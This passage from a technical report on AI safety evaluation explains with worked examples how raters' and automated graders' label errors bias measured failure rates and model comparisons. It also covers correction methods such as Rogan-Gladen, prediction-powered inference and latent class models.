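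The method assumes that raters draw the boundaries between ratings in the same places, so a rater who calls every difference "significant" would distort the results. A strong preference also may not be widely shared. One rater may be certain that a blunt answer is better while half of all raters would be equally certain of the opposite.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. A wide distribution indicates that people would value the response very differently. Comparisons of a single pair of responses can't show how wide the distribution is. Suppose response B has a fixed score of 0, and A's scores across raters follow a normal distribution. If A's mean is 0.25 and its standard deviation is 1, about 60% of raters prefer A. The same is true if the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 4. Comparing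 A with a third response that has a fixed score of −4 distinguishes the two cases. Nearly all raters prefer A in the first case, but only 89% do in the second.

A developer who has such a model can score each response by the low end of its distribution, which penalizes answers that some people would find very bad. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that this made their reward models less likely to favor unsafe responses to jailbreaks. It also preserves minority objections that a majority vote or reliability weighting would remove. However, careless labels widen the distribution too, so a long answer can look controversial because it is tedious to read, and the developer would then be penalizing length.

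## How label errors bias a measured failure rate

When a developer trains a model on noisy labels, some of the random errors average out over many examples, but in a safety evaluation they usually don't. Marking an acceptable response as a failure raises the measured failure rate, and missing a real failure lowers it. When failures are rare, raters have far more chances to mark an acceptable response wrongly than to miss a real failure.

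### From the true rate to the measured rate

Let θ be the true failure rate. The responses that raters mark as failures include the real failures they catch and the acceptable responses they wrongly flag. Adding the two shares gives

$$\text{measured rate} = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

The rater in the report's first example caught 45 of 50 real failures and wrongly flagged 19 of 950 acceptable responses. That makes 64 reported failures in 1,000 responses, or 6.4%, when the true rate is 5%. Subtracting θ from the formula gives the bias:

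$$\text{bias} = (1-\text{specificity}) - (2-\text{sensitivity}-\text{specificity})\,\theta$$

The bias is positive when failures are rare and shrinks as they become more common. It changes sign at

$$\theta^* = \frac{1-\text{specificity}}{2-\text{sensitivity}-\text{specificity}}$$

The two kinds of error cancel out when the true rate is 16.7% for the rater above, and 50% for any rater with equal false positive and false negative rates. Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, give the example of a test with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. It measures a true rate of 10% as 16%, but measures a true rate of 25% correctly. In 1,000 cases at that 25% rate, the test misses 75 of the 250 sick people and wrongly flags 75 of the 750 healthy ones. It therefore flags the correct total of 250 people, although 30% of them are healthy.

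*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same error rates for an automated grader but counts correct answers as positives. The bias therefore changes sign at 75% accuracy, which is the same 25% failure rate.

Under this formula, a model that never fails still has a measured failure rate of 1 − specificity, so improving the model cannot bring the measured rate below that.

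### Why a larger test set doesn't help

In the running example, each rater mislabels 15% of failures as acceptable and 15% of acceptable responses as failures. If 2% of a model's responses are failures, a rater who reads 1,000 of them will, on average, catch 17 of the 20 failures and wrongly flag 147 acceptable responses, for a measured failure rate of 16.4%. The table gives the calculated rates for one rater and for majority votes, with approximate 95% intervals.

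| Label | Error rate of the label | Measured rate | Interval, 1,000 responses | Interval, 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 15.0% | 16.4% | 14.1% to 18.7% | 15.7% to 17.1% |
| Majority of three | 6.1% | 7.8% | 6.2% to 9.5% | 7.3% to 8.4% |
| Majority of five | 2.7% | 4.6% | 3.3% to 5.8% | 4.1% to 5.0% |

None of these intervals includes the true rate of 2%. Testing more responses only narrows the interval around the wrong rate. With one rater, a test of 25 responses would have an interval from about 2% to 31%, which barely includes the true rate, and any larger test would typically exclude it. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* makes the general point that systematic error would remain even in an infinitely large study.

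Extra raters help here only because the example assumes that their errors are independent and that each rater is usually right. If all raters got the same 10% of items wrong and also erred independently on the rest, as in one of the earlier hypothetical groups, a majority of five would be wrong on 13.4% of items, and the measured failure rate would still be about 15%. Pooling can even increase the bias. With the earlier raters who catch only 40% of failures but pass 98% of acceptable responses, a true failure rate of 5% is measured as 3.9% with one rater and 1.6% with a majority of five.

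A 15% error rate is probably an overestimate for ordinary traffic, where most responses are plainly acceptable and raters should rarely flag them. But even a much lower rate of false alarms can inflate the measured failure rate. If raters wrongly flagged only 2% of acceptable responses and caught 85% of failures, a true failure rate of 2% would be measured as 3.7%.

### Comparing two models

Evaluators often care less about a model's exact failure rate than about whether it is safer than another model. If raters have the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, then

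$$\text{measured difference} = (\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1) \times \text{true difference}$$

The multiplier is 0.7 in the running example. If a new version of a model cuts the true failure rate from 40% to 20%, the measured rate falls from 43% to 29%, so a halving looks like a drop of about a third. The distortion is much worse at low rates, where a fall from 2% to 1% appears as a fall from 16.4% to 15.7%, a reduction of only 4%. The measured rate still moves in the same direction as the true rate, so a larger test set is useful for this comparison.

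If raters make different errors on the two models, the model with the higher measured failure rate may not be the one that fails more often. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *Comparison requires valid measurement* for attack success rates, which are failure rates on prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. The judge of success can be a person or an automated grader. In their example, the judge is equally accurate on two systems, but the measured rates still differ when the true rates do not. Attacks on each system succeed 50% of the time, and the judge labels 80% of the responses from each correctly, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply that the judge catches 90% of the successful attacks on one system and wrongly flags 30% of the failed ones, compared with 76% and 16% on the other.

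A small difference in rater specificity can reverse the ranking of two models by measured failure rate. In this constructed example, raters catch 90% of failures from either model, but they wrongly flag 2% of model A's acceptable responses and 6% of model B's.

| Per 1,000 responses | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 60 | 40 |
| Failures that raters catch | 54 | 36 |
| Acceptable responses that raters flag | 19 | 58 |
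| Measured failure rate | 7.3% | 9.4% |
| Share of labels that are correct | 97.5% | 93.8% |

Model B is safer but has the higher measured failure rate. With 1,000 responses per model, the measured difference would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 10,000, it would be highly significant, so the larger test would make the evaluators more confident in the wrong conclusion.

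Models differ in style, so raters may make more errors on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues mention that two automated graders often mistook an older model's distinctive way of responding safely for harm. The model was Claude 2.1. Human raters can make the same mistake, as some did in DICES when the model changed the subject. If a model changes the subject in 10% of its responses and 40% of raters flag those responses as harmful, its measured failure rate rises by 4 percentage points. A model that refuses outright avoids this increase. The three psychiatrists' disagreement also varied between models. Goldstein and colleagues argue that, without precise estimates of the error rates, the most defensible assumption is that they differ between groups.

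*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that grader errors reversed the ranking of two models in real data. The study compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam-style questions with known answers. Gemma's accuracy in biology was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but two language models acting as graders put it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Both 95% intervals excluded zero. The graders underrated Gemma and overrated Qwen, so the errors added up. In math, where the two models were 0.3 points apart, the graders reported gaps of 4.6 and 3.8 points. Fiedler did not test human raters, who may be more even-handed between models, but the same formula applies to their labels.

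Label errors also affect comparisons of attack methods. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a case in which the attack that seemed most successful ranked last after an adjustment for the grader's false positives.

### When failures are very rare

When failures are rare, even a low false positive rate can greatly inflate the measured failure rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Suppose this share is 0.1%, and the labeler catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. Out of a million views, 1,000 are of violating content. The labeler flags 900 of these and 999 others, so the measured rate is about 0.19%, almost twice the true rate. More than half of the flagged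 views are of acceptable content.

Missed violations matter much less. If the labeler caught only half of the violations, the total would be 1,499, which is closer to the true count even though the labeler is worse. Dobi and colleagues therefore concentrate on reducing false positives.

They also treat sudden rises in the measured rate as suspect. If the false positive rate rose from 0.1% to 0.15%, the measured rate would rise by 26% with no change in the content. Before accepting a rise, they label the same items again and send the most influential ones to experts. They add that most false positives are borderline material, so the inflated figure still reflects a worse experience for users. This reasonably supports using the figure to measure user experience, but not to estimate how often content breaks the policy.

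Pinterest's labeler is a language model, but the paper also gives some evidence about human reviewers. On two sets of items with expert labels, a majority vote of three trained reviewers had a false positive rate 1.9 and 1.3 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's. Since a rate can't be negative, the single reviewers must have wrongly flagged at least 1.9% and 1.3% of the acceptable items. With a false positive rate of 1.9%, a true prevalence of 0.1% would be measured as about 2%, twenty times the true value. The test sets probably contained harder cases than the ordinary stream of content, so these figures probably overstate the error on ordinary content. Even so, a reviewer would have to be far more accurate on ordinary content to measure a rate of 0.1% well.

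Repeated attempts compound the problem. Some jailbreak tests generate K responses to each prompt and count a failure if the judge flags any of them. If the judge wrongly flags a fraction f of acceptable responses, and these errors are independent, then *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the chance of at least one false alarm as

$$1-(1-f)^K$$

If f is 1% and each prompt gets 50 attempts, a model that never fails would appear to fail on 39% of prompts. Errors on responses to the same prompt are probably correlated, which would reduce this figure.

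#### Testing a detector against faulty labels

Label errors also distort tests of automated graders and safety classifiers, because evaluators score these systems against human reference labels. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated the medical equivalent, with 10,000 cases and a detector that makes no mistakes. At a prevalence of 10%, there are 1,000 positive cases. If the reference labels have perfect sensitivity but a specificity of 90%, they include another 900 false positives. The detector correctly ignores those 900, so it appears to catch only 1,000 of 1,900 positives, or 53%. (The paper's abstract pairs this result with a specificity of 95%, but that would give 69%.)

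The apparent sensitivity falls further as positives become rarer. The same calculation gives 81% at a prevalence of 30% and 17% at 2%. A safety team could therefore reject a good classifier, or retrain it to copy its raters' false alarms.

#### OpenAI's estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. Label errors bias these shares of users in the same way they bias a model's failure rate. A system that wrongly flagged 7 users in 10,000 would report 0.07% even if no user showed signs of psychosis or mania. If it wrongly flagged 5 in 10,000 and caught 80% of real cases, a reported 0.07% would correspond to a true rate of about 0.025%.

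OpenAI acknowledges that catching a useful share of these conversations means tolerating some false positives. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also warns that its estimates may change materially. But the post does not give the detection system's sensitivity or false positive rate, so readers cannot tell whether the true rates are higher or lower than the published ones. If the system had a low false positive rate but missed many cases, the published figures would be too low.

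### Strict and lenient raters

When only one person rates each response, that person's strictness affects the measured failure rate. Suppose 5% of responses are failures. A strict rater who catches 95% of them but passes only 85% of acceptable responses reports a failure rate of 19%. A lenient rater who catches 70% of failures and passes 99% of acceptable responses reports 4.5%. The lenient rater's figure is closer to the true rate only because the missed failures and false alarms nearly offset each other.

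If a strict rater and a more lenient one each label a random half of the responses, the measured failure rate is about 11.7%. If the strict rater labels only a fifth of the responses in the next evaluation, the rate falls to 7.4%. The model would seem to fail over a third less often, although only the division of labeling between the raters had changed. Assigning one rater to each model would be worse, because the difference between raters would look like a difference between models.

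If responses are randomly assigned so that every rater gets a mix from both models being compared, strict and lenient raters affect both failure rates in the same way on average. A large enough test will then rank the models correctly, unless a rater is stricter toward one model's style. Random assignment also reveals differences in strictness even when no two raters label the same response. If one rater flags 19% of a large random sample and another flags 4.5% of theirs, they must be applying different standards, although the figures don't show whose standard is better.

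The usual confidence interval for a failure rate leaves out the error that comes from the choice of raters, because it treats every response as an independent observation. Suppose the failure rates that different raters report for the same responses have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. If five raters are drawn at random, the choice of raters alone gives the overall rate a standard error of 2.7 points, no matter how many responses each rater reads.

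### When relative claims survive

A claim that one model fails twice as often as another can be right even if both measured rates are wrong. If raters never flag an acceptable response, each measured rate is the true rate θ times the sensitivity, so the sensitivity cancels in the ratio of the two rates if it is the same for both models. Cappelleri and Chambers (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, give the example of a treatment that helps 80% of patients and a control that helps 40%. With perfect specificity, the measured ratio is 2 at any sensitivity they consider. With a specificity of 95% and perfect sensitivity, it falls to 1.88.

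That loss is small because the outcomes in their example are common. If the true rates are 2% and 1%, the same 95% specificity reduces the ratio from 2 to 1.16. In simulations of vaccine studies, *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* found almost no bias in the relative effect when specificity was perfect and sensitivity was equal in both groups. At 99% specificity, the vaccine's measured effect was noticeably too weak. When sensitivity differed between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, the direction of the bias could depend on which group's was higher.

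When estimating the ratio of two failure rates, avoiding false positives is more important than catching every failure. In the running example, the true rates are 2% and 1%, a ratio of 2, but the measured ratio is 1.04 with one rater and 1.13 with a majority of three. Counting a failure only when two raters both flag it gives 1.24 and takes fewer labels than the majority vote. This rule misses 28% of failures, so it is poor for finding dangerous responses, but it is better for comparing two rates when failures are rare.

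Many evaluations compare failure rates between models. OpenAI's clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from a then-new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. If the clinicians had the same error rates on both models, false positives would have made the percentage reduction look smaller than it was. If the new model's tone led them to overlook more of its failures, the true reduction could have been smaller than reported.

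The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades most systems by dividing their measured failure rate by that of a reference system. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that the benchmark's automated grader missed 16.4% of violations and flagged 37.9% of acceptable responses in a set of 859 responses. They caution against treating the absolute failure rates as precise, but consider the grader stable enough for relative grades, which they expect to offset some of the error common to all systems.

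Division does not cancel the effect of false positives, however, because they add to both rates. Suppose the reference system fails 2% of the time and another system 8%, and the grader catches 84% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable responses. The measured rates are 6.6% and 11.3%, so the measured ratio is 1.7, while the true ratio is 4. On the benchmark's scale, the second system would be rated "Fair" instead of "Poor".

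The published error rates can't describe the benchmark as a whole. If the grader had flagged 37.9% of all acceptable responses, the average measured failure rate could not have been below 37.9%, but it was 11.1% on plain prompts and 18.7% on adversarial ones. The 859 responses were probably harder to judge than the rest. Some of the apparent grader errors may also be mistakes in the reference labels, since only one person labeled each response, except for 40 that nine people labeled. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the grader's errors may vary between systems and between plain and adversarial prompts, in which case even the ranking of the systems could be wrong.

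## Correcting failure rates when the human labels are imperfect

An evaluator who knows how often labels are wrong can calculate the true failure rate from the measured one. The arithmetic is easy, but the result depends heavily on the error rates used. Evaluators usually estimate those rates by comparing an automated grader's labels with human labels they treat as correct. If each of those human labels came from a single rater, the correction reproduces the raters' mistakes.

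### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the bias formula for the true rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\text{measured rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a rater catches 90% of failures, passes 98% of acceptable responses and reports a failure rate of 6.4%. The corrected rate is (0.064 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 5%. In the running example, the same formula corrects a measured 16.4% to 2%.

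When failures are rare, a small error in the specificity estimate can change the corrected rate a lot. In the running example, the corrected rate is 2% with specificity at 85%. If the evaluator estimates specificity at 84% instead, the corrected rate falls to 0.6%, and at 86% it rises to 3.4%. At 83%, it is negative. Errors in sensitivity matter far less. Estimating sensitivity at 75% instead of 85% raises the corrected rate only from 2% to 2.3%.

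### What it costs to estimate the error rates

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people label a calibration set that the grader has also labeled. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this step. It rests on the variance

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_F} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_A}}{(\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1)^2}$$

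where p is the measured rate on n test responses, and the calibration set contains m_F failures and m_A acceptable responses. Running the grader on more responses shrinks only the first term. The other two shrink only when people label more of the calibration set.

In one example, they report that about 200 calibration labels give an interval less than 0.1 wide (10 percentage points). The grader in that example catches 70% of wrong answers, passes 90% of right ones and marks 70% of all answers wrong, so the corrected failure rate is exactly 100%. This favors a narrow interval, because an interval can't extend beyond 100% and more than half of this one is cut off. Even with the cut-off, their published formula gives a width of about 0.13 for 200 labels split evenly between right and wrong answers, and it takes about 180 of each to get below 0.1. If the grader had marked half of the answers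 wrong, 200 labels would have given a width of about 0.21. On real data, which consisted of people's votes between pairs of chatbot responses, their intervals had average widths of 0.18 to 0.27.

One can also estimate the failure rate from human labels alone. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected grader estimate is more precise. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% when half of the responses are failures, and about 98% when 2% are. None of the seven graders they tested on the chatbot votes was accurate enough, though one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

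### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the calibration labels only to learn about the grader. But if people label a random sample of the test responses, that sample also contains direct information about the failure rate. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this information. It starts with the grader's rate on the large set and adds the average difference between human and grader labels on the small one:

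$$\hat\theta = \text{grader's rate (large set)} + \left[\text{human rate} - \text{grader's rate}\right]\text{(small set)}$$

Suppose the grader flags 16.4% of 100,000 responses. People check 1,000 responses and find 20 failures, while the grader flags 164 of the same 1,000. The estimated failure rate is then 16.4% + (2.0% − 16.4%) = 2.0%. A later version of the method multiplies the grader's rates by a weight chosen from the data, so that a poor grader has little influence on the estimate.

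The table gives calculated 95% margins of error for a true failure rate of 2%. The calculations assume 1,000 randomly chosen responses with correct human labels, unlimited grader labels, and a grader that errs equally often in both directions.

| Method | Grader errs 15% of the time | 2% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.9 points | ±0.9 | ±0.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±3.2 | ±0.9 | ±0.4 |
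| Prediction-powered, unweighted | ±2.2 | ±0.9 | ±0.4 |
| Prediction-powered, weighted | ±0.8 | ±0.6 | ±0.4 |

At the running example's 15% error rate, the grader is nearly useless for measuring rare failures. Unlimited grader labels would help the weighted method only about as much as 75 more human labels.

Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan-Gladen because it works even when the calibration and test sets have different failure rates. Evaluators often build calibration sets with many failures to study the grader's mistakes. Suppose half of the calibration responses are failures and the grader errs 15% of the time in each direction. Its missed failures and false alarms cancel out, so the human and grader failure rates on the calibration set are both 50%. Unweighted prediction-powered inference therefore leaves the grader's test-set rate of 16.4% unchanged, whereas Rogan-Gladen corrects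 it to 2%. This advantage disappears if people label a random sample of the test responses, and it depends on the grader having the same error rates on both sets. A calibration set with many failures may also have more difficult cases, on which the grader errs more.

### Passing a threshold, and bounding the grader's errors

A developer may only need to know whether a failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into the rate the grader would report on average for a model exactly at the limit. In the running example, a 5% limit becomes 0.85 × 5% + 0.15 × 95%, or 18.5%. The model passes only if its measured rate is below that figure by a margin that covers the sampling error in both the test and the calibration set.

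With 10,000 grader labels and 1,000 random human labels, the measured rate would have to be below about 16.5% for a model to pass. A model with a true rate of 2% has an expected measured rate of 16.4%, so it would pass only about half the time. A test that used just the 1,000 human labels would pass it almost every time. Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which their test outperforms one that uses only human labels, and they recommend using that condition to choose a grader. In their experiments, their test did better than human labels alone when the grader was good, but prediction-powered tests usually did better still. They accept the weaker performance because their method shows which of the grader's error rates is causing the problem.

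Their abstract states a guarantee for finite samples, but the theorem includes an extra error that vanishes only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare, which is when its accuracy matters most for safety testing.

When human labels are scarce, the estimated error rates can be implausible. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate together with the grader's sensitivity and false positive rate, and restrict the sensitivity and false positive rate to ranges. The ranges are calculated from the human labels and by default have a 75% probability of containing the true value. This adds a little bias but reduces variance. Mean squared error fell by up to about 9% compared with other methods, and by about 30% when they also grouped responses by the grader's confidence.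 If most of that error is sampling error, the 9% reduction is about what 10% more human labels would achieve.

The analysis also shows that when failures are rare, the bounds on the false positive rate need to be more accurate than those on sensitivity. With a 2% failure rate, a small error in the assumed false positive rate biases the result 49 times as much as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity. The theory treats the bounds as fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover deriving them from the same labels used for the estimate.

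### The human label as truth

All these methods treat the human label as correct. Lee and colleagues assume in a footnote that people don't disagree or that some protocol settles their disagreements. Feng and colleagues warn that their test certifies a model only relative to the calibration labels, including any biases in them.

In the running example, this premise can turn a correct measurement into a wrong one. Suppose a perfect grader reports the true failure rate of 2%, and one rater with a 15% error rate labels 1,000 random responses for calibration. The rater flags 164 of them, of which only 17 are real failures. The grader flags those 17, so its apparent sensitivity is 17/164, or 10.4%. It passes 833 of the 836 responses that the rater passed, so its apparent specificity is 99.6%. The corrected rate is

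$$\frac{0.0200 + 0.9964 - 1}{0.1037 + 0.9964 - 1} = 0.164$$

The correction replaces the right answer, 2%, with the 16.4% that the rater would report. Prediction-powered inference gives the same result, because 2% + (16.4% − 2%) = 16.4%. With a random calibration sample, both methods estimate the average human label, regardless of how accurate the grader is. Adding more grader labels only narrows the confidence interval around the rater's figure.

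Noisy calibration labels also make the Rogan-Gladen method unreliable when the calibration set has a different failure rate from the responses being evaluated. The grader's apparent error rates then depend on how common failures are in the calibration set, because that affects the share of the rater's flags that are false alarms. If half of the calibration responses were failures, the perfect grader would appear to have a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, and its correct estimate of 2% would become (0.02 − 0.15) / 0.7, or −19%, which the evaluator would probably report as zero.

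An evaluator who knows the rater's error rates can correct the estimated failure rate a second time, from 16.4% to 2%. Those error rates have to come from an outside check, such as running the code, unless raters' errors are independent and symmetric. Having several people label each calibration response also helps. If their errors are independent, calibrating to the majority label of five raters would give an estimate of 4.6% instead of 16.4%.

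### Scoring a grader against noisy labels

The same noise lowers a grader's measured accuracy. If the human labels have an independent error rate of e in both directions, a grader with accuracy a matches them with probability

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)a$$

The second term on the left covers items where the grader and the rater are both wrong. The table uses the running example's 15% error rate for each rater.

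| Grader's true accuracy | Matches one rater | Matches majority of three | Matches majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85.0% | 93.9% | 97.3% |
| 90% | 78.0% | 85.1% | 87.9% |
| 85% | 74.5% | 80.7% | 83.1% |

A team that required 90% agreement with single-rater labels would reject a perfect grader. Noise in the labels also shrinks the measured difference between graders. A 10-point gap in accuracy becomes a 7-point gap in agreement with one rater, so the team needs more items to detect it.

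When raters share mistakes, a more accurate grader can agree with the majority label less often than a less accurate one. If the majority label is wrong on 10% of items, a perfect grader matches it on 90%, while a grader that repeats all the raters' mistakes matches it on 100%.

*A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows that the correlation between reference errors and grader errors can be calculated from at least two graders and two sets of reference labels, if a single shared factor explains the graders' common errors. Both real panels in the paper, one of people and one of language models, failed its check of that assumption, so the method has not yet been validly applied to real data.

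### Is the grader better than a person?

Papers often defend a grader by reporting that it agrees with a human consensus more than people agree with one another. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) had three experts judge whether each of 100 responses from a range of models was unsafe. Their grader, GPT-5.1, agreed with the majority of the experts on 90% of the responses (95% interval, 83% to 95%), while pairs of experts agreed on only 82%. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the grader is a reliable substitute for expert evaluation.

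This comparison favors the grader, because a consensus is easier to match than one person. If each expert erred independently on 10% of responses, two experts would agree on 82% of them, and the majority of three would be wrong on 2.8%. A fourth expert, no better than the others, would match that majority on 0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028, or about 88%. About 6 points of the grader's 8-point advantage would therefore come from comparing it with a majority instead of one expert, and the remaining 2 points are well within the margin of error.

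Some of these figures don't depend on assumptions about errors. With three experts and two labels, an average pairwise agreement of 82% means the experts were unanimous on 73 responses and split two to one on the other 27. The average expert therefore matched the majority on 91% of responses, slightly more often than the grader did. The comparison favors the experts, because each expert's own vote helped form the majority.

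A leave-one-out comparison avoids both problems. The evaluator removes one expert, scores that expert and the grader against the remaining experts' labels, and repeats this for each expert. If there were four experts, the majority label of the remaining three would serve as the reference. With only three experts, the remaining two can disagree, so the simplest version averages the agreement with each of them separately. The experts' score is then the published 82%, and the grader's score is its average agreement with individual experts.

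Golchin and Wetter don't report the grader's average agreement with individual experts, but we can work out its range from their numbers. The grader disagreed with the majority on 10 responses. Its average agreement was 81% if the experts were unanimous on all 10, and about 88% if they were split on all 10. The grader was therefore somewhere between one point worse and six points better than an expert on this sample.

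The same calculation favors the grader more clearly on a second question, whether a response's content was practical. The grader matched the majority on 94% of responses, and pairs of experts agreed on 77%, so its average agreement with individual experts must have been between 83% and 87%. But according to the paper, one label was far more common than the other, so a grader that nearly always chose the common label could also have scored well. Measuring agreement separately for each label would show whether this grader did so.

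### Do the error rates carry over?

An evaluator may calibrate a grader once and apply the same correction to every new model. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the bias this causes. If the subscripts mark the calibration data and the new model, it is

$$\frac{\theta(\text{sens}_{\text{new}} - \text{sens}_{\text{cal}}) + (1-\theta)(\text{spec}_{\text{cal}} - \text{spec}_{\text{new}})}{\text{sens}_{\text{cal}} + \text{spec}_{\text{cal}} - 1}$$

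Suppose a grader has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity on the calibration data, but its specificity is only 95% on a new model. If the new model's true failure rate is 2%, correcting with the calibration values gives a rate of 5.3%.

Changes of that size are plausible. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three graders that judged whether AI agents had completed tasks on the web. The graders recognized 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. An agent that takes more steps would therefore look worse even if it succeeded as often. In a partly simulated benchmark with four agents, applying the same correction to all of them gave estimates that were off by up to 25 percentage points and never put all four in the correct order in 250 trials.

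*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four safety graders, all now old, on responses from four open models, using five methods designed to provoke harmful output. It compared the graders with human labels on 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless. The graders mostly did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. On responses to plain requests, one grader matched the human labels 45% of the time for a Llama model and 58% for a larger Gemma model. Combining graders didn't solve the problem. On some kinds of request, they were nearly unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels.

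People labeled only responses that another grader had already flagged as harmful, so the near-chance figures don't describe graders' accuracy on a whole evaluation. By the paper's counts, people considered only about 22% of those responses harmful. The harmless responses in the test were therefore ones that a grader had already misjudged, and graders tend to make the same mistakes. The test included few obvious refusals, which most graders get right. The labels also recorded whether the model complied with the request, even if its information was wrong, so a grader built to detect real danger would label some responses differently.

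The selection makes it impossible to estimate the graders' overall sensitivity and specificity from these labels. But the selection doesn't easily explain why accuracy varied so much between models and test methods, since every response had passed through the same filter. That variation is good evidence against reusing one set of error rates across them.

Ameur and colleagues recommend that people label a random sample of each model's responses, drawn with known probabilities. The estimate works like prediction-powered inference, except that it weights each audited response by the inverse of its selection probability, so auditors can concentrate on doubtful cases without biasing the result. In the four-agent benchmark, where the audit labels were correct by construction, the bias stayed below 0.3 percentage points.

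### Estimating failure rates without a reference label

Latent class models don't need a reference label. They treat the correct label as a hidden variable and infer it from the pattern of agreement among raters, as the Dawid-Skene method does for preference pairs. Two raters aren't enough to estimate a failure rate, because their labels form a two-by-two table with three independent numbers, and there are five unknowns (the failure rate and each rater's sensitivity and specificity). With three raters, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns.

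The solution requires the raters' errors to be independent once the correct label is known. Let c_jk be the covariance of two raters' labels, which is how much more often both flag a response than they would if their labels were unrelated. Let T be the matching quantity for all three, the average product of their deviations from their own flag rates. If J is a rater's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, Ameur and colleagues give

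$$c_{jk} = \theta(1-\theta)J_jJ_k, \qquad T = \theta(1-\theta)(1-2\theta)J_1J_2J_3$$

Squaring T and dividing by the three covariances cancels every J:

$$\frac{T^2}{c_{12}\,c_{13}\,c_{23}} = \frac{(1-2\theta)^2}{\theta(1-\theta)} = \frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)} - 4$$

In the running example, each covariance is 0.0096 and T is 0.00645, so the ratio is about 47. Then θ(1 − θ) is 1/51, or 0.0196, and the failure rate is 2%, although every rater reports a rate of 16.4%. The positive sign of T rules out the other solution, 98%, as long as each rater is better than chance.

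The estimate depends on the small number of responses that all three raters flag. Among 1,000 responses, they would all flag about 16, compared with about 4 if their labels were unrelated, so a few more or fewer would change the estimate considerably.

A majority vote needs a grader that errs less than half the time on right answers and on wrong ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which models repeated judgments by one grader, requires only that the grader do better than chance, meaning that its two error rates add up to less than 1. The paper's smallest model accepted 79% of wrong answers and rejected 12% of right ones, so a majority of its votes would accept nearly every wrong answer. A latent class model can in principle still separate right answers from wrong ones, but it would do so poorly because the error rates add up to 0.91,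 close to the limit.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Without it, as *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains, the data generally give only a range for the failure rate. A model that wrongly assumes independence can still fit the labels perfectly. Suppose a vague rule makes all raters see the same 3% of acceptable responses as failures, and each rater independently departs from that shared reading 15% of the time. The method would return 4.9%, the failure rate under the shared reading, and nothing in the labels would show that the reading was wrong. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) rightly describes the hidden quantity in its model of a grader panel as the panel's shared preference, and uses correct labels only to test the results.

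In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of the three-grader estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the graders' mistakes became more correlated. Auditing a random 10% of the responses kept the average error below 1 point throughout. They recommend the audit as the default whenever there is a budget for human labels, with the three graders as a secondary check. If single raters did the auditing, however, the estimate would move toward the rate those raters report.

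## How many raters and how many items

A team with a fixed budget for ratings has to choose between rating more items and having more people rate each one. One rating per item is usually enough to estimate an average over many items, such as a failure rate, if enough different people do the rating. When the label of each item matters, each item needs several ratings.

### Raters needed for a target reliability

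Solving the Spearman-Brown formula for k gives the number of raters whose average score reaches a chosen reliability:

$$k = \frac{\text{target}\,(1-\text{single})}{\text{single}\,(1-\text{target})}$$

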